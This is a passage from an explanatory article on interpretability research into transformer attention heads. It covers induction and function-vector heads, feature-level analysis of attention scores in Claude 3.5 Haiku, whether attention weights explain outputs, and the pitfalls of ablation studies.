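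This correlation made the first ablation results hard to interpret. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with examples more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test without removing any head that was in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop.

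The answer also depends on how one measures learning from context. Earlier work compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Both results hold because the two measures test different abilities, and a head can be important for one and almost irrelevant to the other.

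Roles can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first scored high on induction and then lost that behaviour, but no induction head made the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads perform several functions at once, which would lower their induction scores as their attention patterns become more varied.

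### What labels leave out

The usual induction score counts attention only when the current token has occurred before in exactly the same form. Using *HeadVis*, Anthropic's tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that this score misses much of what later heads do. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, heads in early layers often perform literal induction, while heads in middle layers perform looser versions that match words across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

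One such head matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and predicts another line break. Its value-output part copies the attended token, as in literal induction, so only the query-key part differs. An early and a later induction head can therefore write in the same way while attending to different positions, unlike the name movers and copy-suppression heads, which attend to the same positions but write differently.

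A head can also have several unrelated roles. One early head in the same model attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", between the parts of other long words, and from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line length. Its overlap with another head would therefore depend on whether the test text was history, technical prose or poetry. Even a clear label can be incomplete. For example, when Luger and colleagues varied the year, they found that the head attends strongly from the last three digits to the first only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not visible in its attention patterns on ordinary text.

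In a passage about a trip to Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The word itself was irrelevant, but an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head responds when one place doesn't fit with others, and replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced its attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Two heads with this position in their top-k sets might read different things there, one the word "a" and the other the country.

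To explain why a head attends where it does, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the residual stream into features, directions that represent recognisable concepts. If feature $f$ has direction $u_f$, strength $z_f$ at the query position and strength $z'_f$ at the position the head might attend to, the attention score before the softmax is, up to scaling and some leftover terms,

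$$s \approx \sum_{f,g} z_f\, z'_g\, \left(u_f^\top W_{QK}\, u_g\right)$$

Each term shows how much one pair of concepts raises or lowers a head's attention score. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two concepts match. Other heads attended to "banana" from a wrong colour, such as "red". The method explains the score a head gives each position, but it doesn't directly explain how that position's weight depends on the scores of the other positions.

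### Do attention weights explain outputs?

Researchers have long objected to explaining a model's output by where its heads attend. Wang and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) when they warn that explanations of models can mislead. Tan and colleagues note that later components may override a head that attends strongly to a token, and that a head with diffuse attention may still write the information that matters. Attention can also mislead in copy-suppression heads, where strong attention to a name can make that name less likely.

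The usual reply is that attention still limits what a head can read. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much head $h$ contributes to the effect of a feature at position $i$ on a feature at position $t$ in the next layer. With the same symbols for directions and strengths,

$$\text{contribution}_h = a^{(h)}_{t,i} \; z_i\, z_t \left(u_t^\top W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} u_i\right)$$

The attention weight $a^{(h)}_{t,i}$ multiplies everything else, so if it is zero, the head carries nothing from that position. If it is large, the contribution can still be positive, negative or zero. A position with a weight of 0.02 can contribute more than one with a weight of 0.5 if its term in brackets is 50 times as large.

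Sometimes the attention pattern decides the answer. In the banana example, the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of the relevant heads. The heads that respond to a match then attended less to "banana", those that respond to a mismatch attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". But attention patterns explain an output only together with what each head writes, and a position's content may come from elsewhere in the text, as the Zambian example shows.

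### The limits of ablation

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a head by replacing the head's output, and the result depends on the replacement. Setting the output to zero can disrupt later components adapted to its typical value. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced it with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is correct but keeps the information that the head writes some name. An average over more varied text would remove both and could make the same head look more important.

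Backup heads make important heads look dispensable, and not only in GPT-2. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to change Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour in an induction task. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate for the intervention when their attention patterns are not frozen.

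A large effect, in turn, doesn't show that a head has only the role in its label. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, trained a classifier on head outputs to find heads linked to eight functions, including retrieving information from the prompt and recalling stored knowledge. They then almost silenced each group and counted how many answers stayed close to the original ones:

| Heads silenced | Llama3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
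|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85% | 84% | 75% | 54% |
| Retrieval | 8% | 33% | 38% | 58% |
| Recall | 75% | 38% | 71% | 30% |

In Qwen3-8B, silencing each group of heads mainly affected that group's own function. In Llama3.1-8B, silencing the retrieval heads damaged recall at least as much as silencing the recall heads did. Some heads may serve both functions, or recall questions may also require retrieval, since the prompts included earlier questions and answers. On a second measure of answer similarity, silencing the recall heads damaged recall more than silencing the retrieval heads did in both models, so the result depends on the choice of measure, as it did for induction heads.

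Removing two heads separately and then together gives more information about how they divide their work. Suppose that each row below shows the change in the right answer's logit for a different pair of heads in adjacent layers:

| Relationship | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Each can replace the other | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B needs what A writes | −2 | −2 | −2 |
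| Opposite effects | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Any of these pairs could have a high top-k overlap, and ablating only one head would not distinguish all of them. For instance, removing only A gives −2 both when B needs A's output and when B opposes A. Real results would be harder to interpret, because other heads also change after each removal. Freezing those heads' attention patterns would reduce the problem, but their outputs could still change even though they attend to the same positions.
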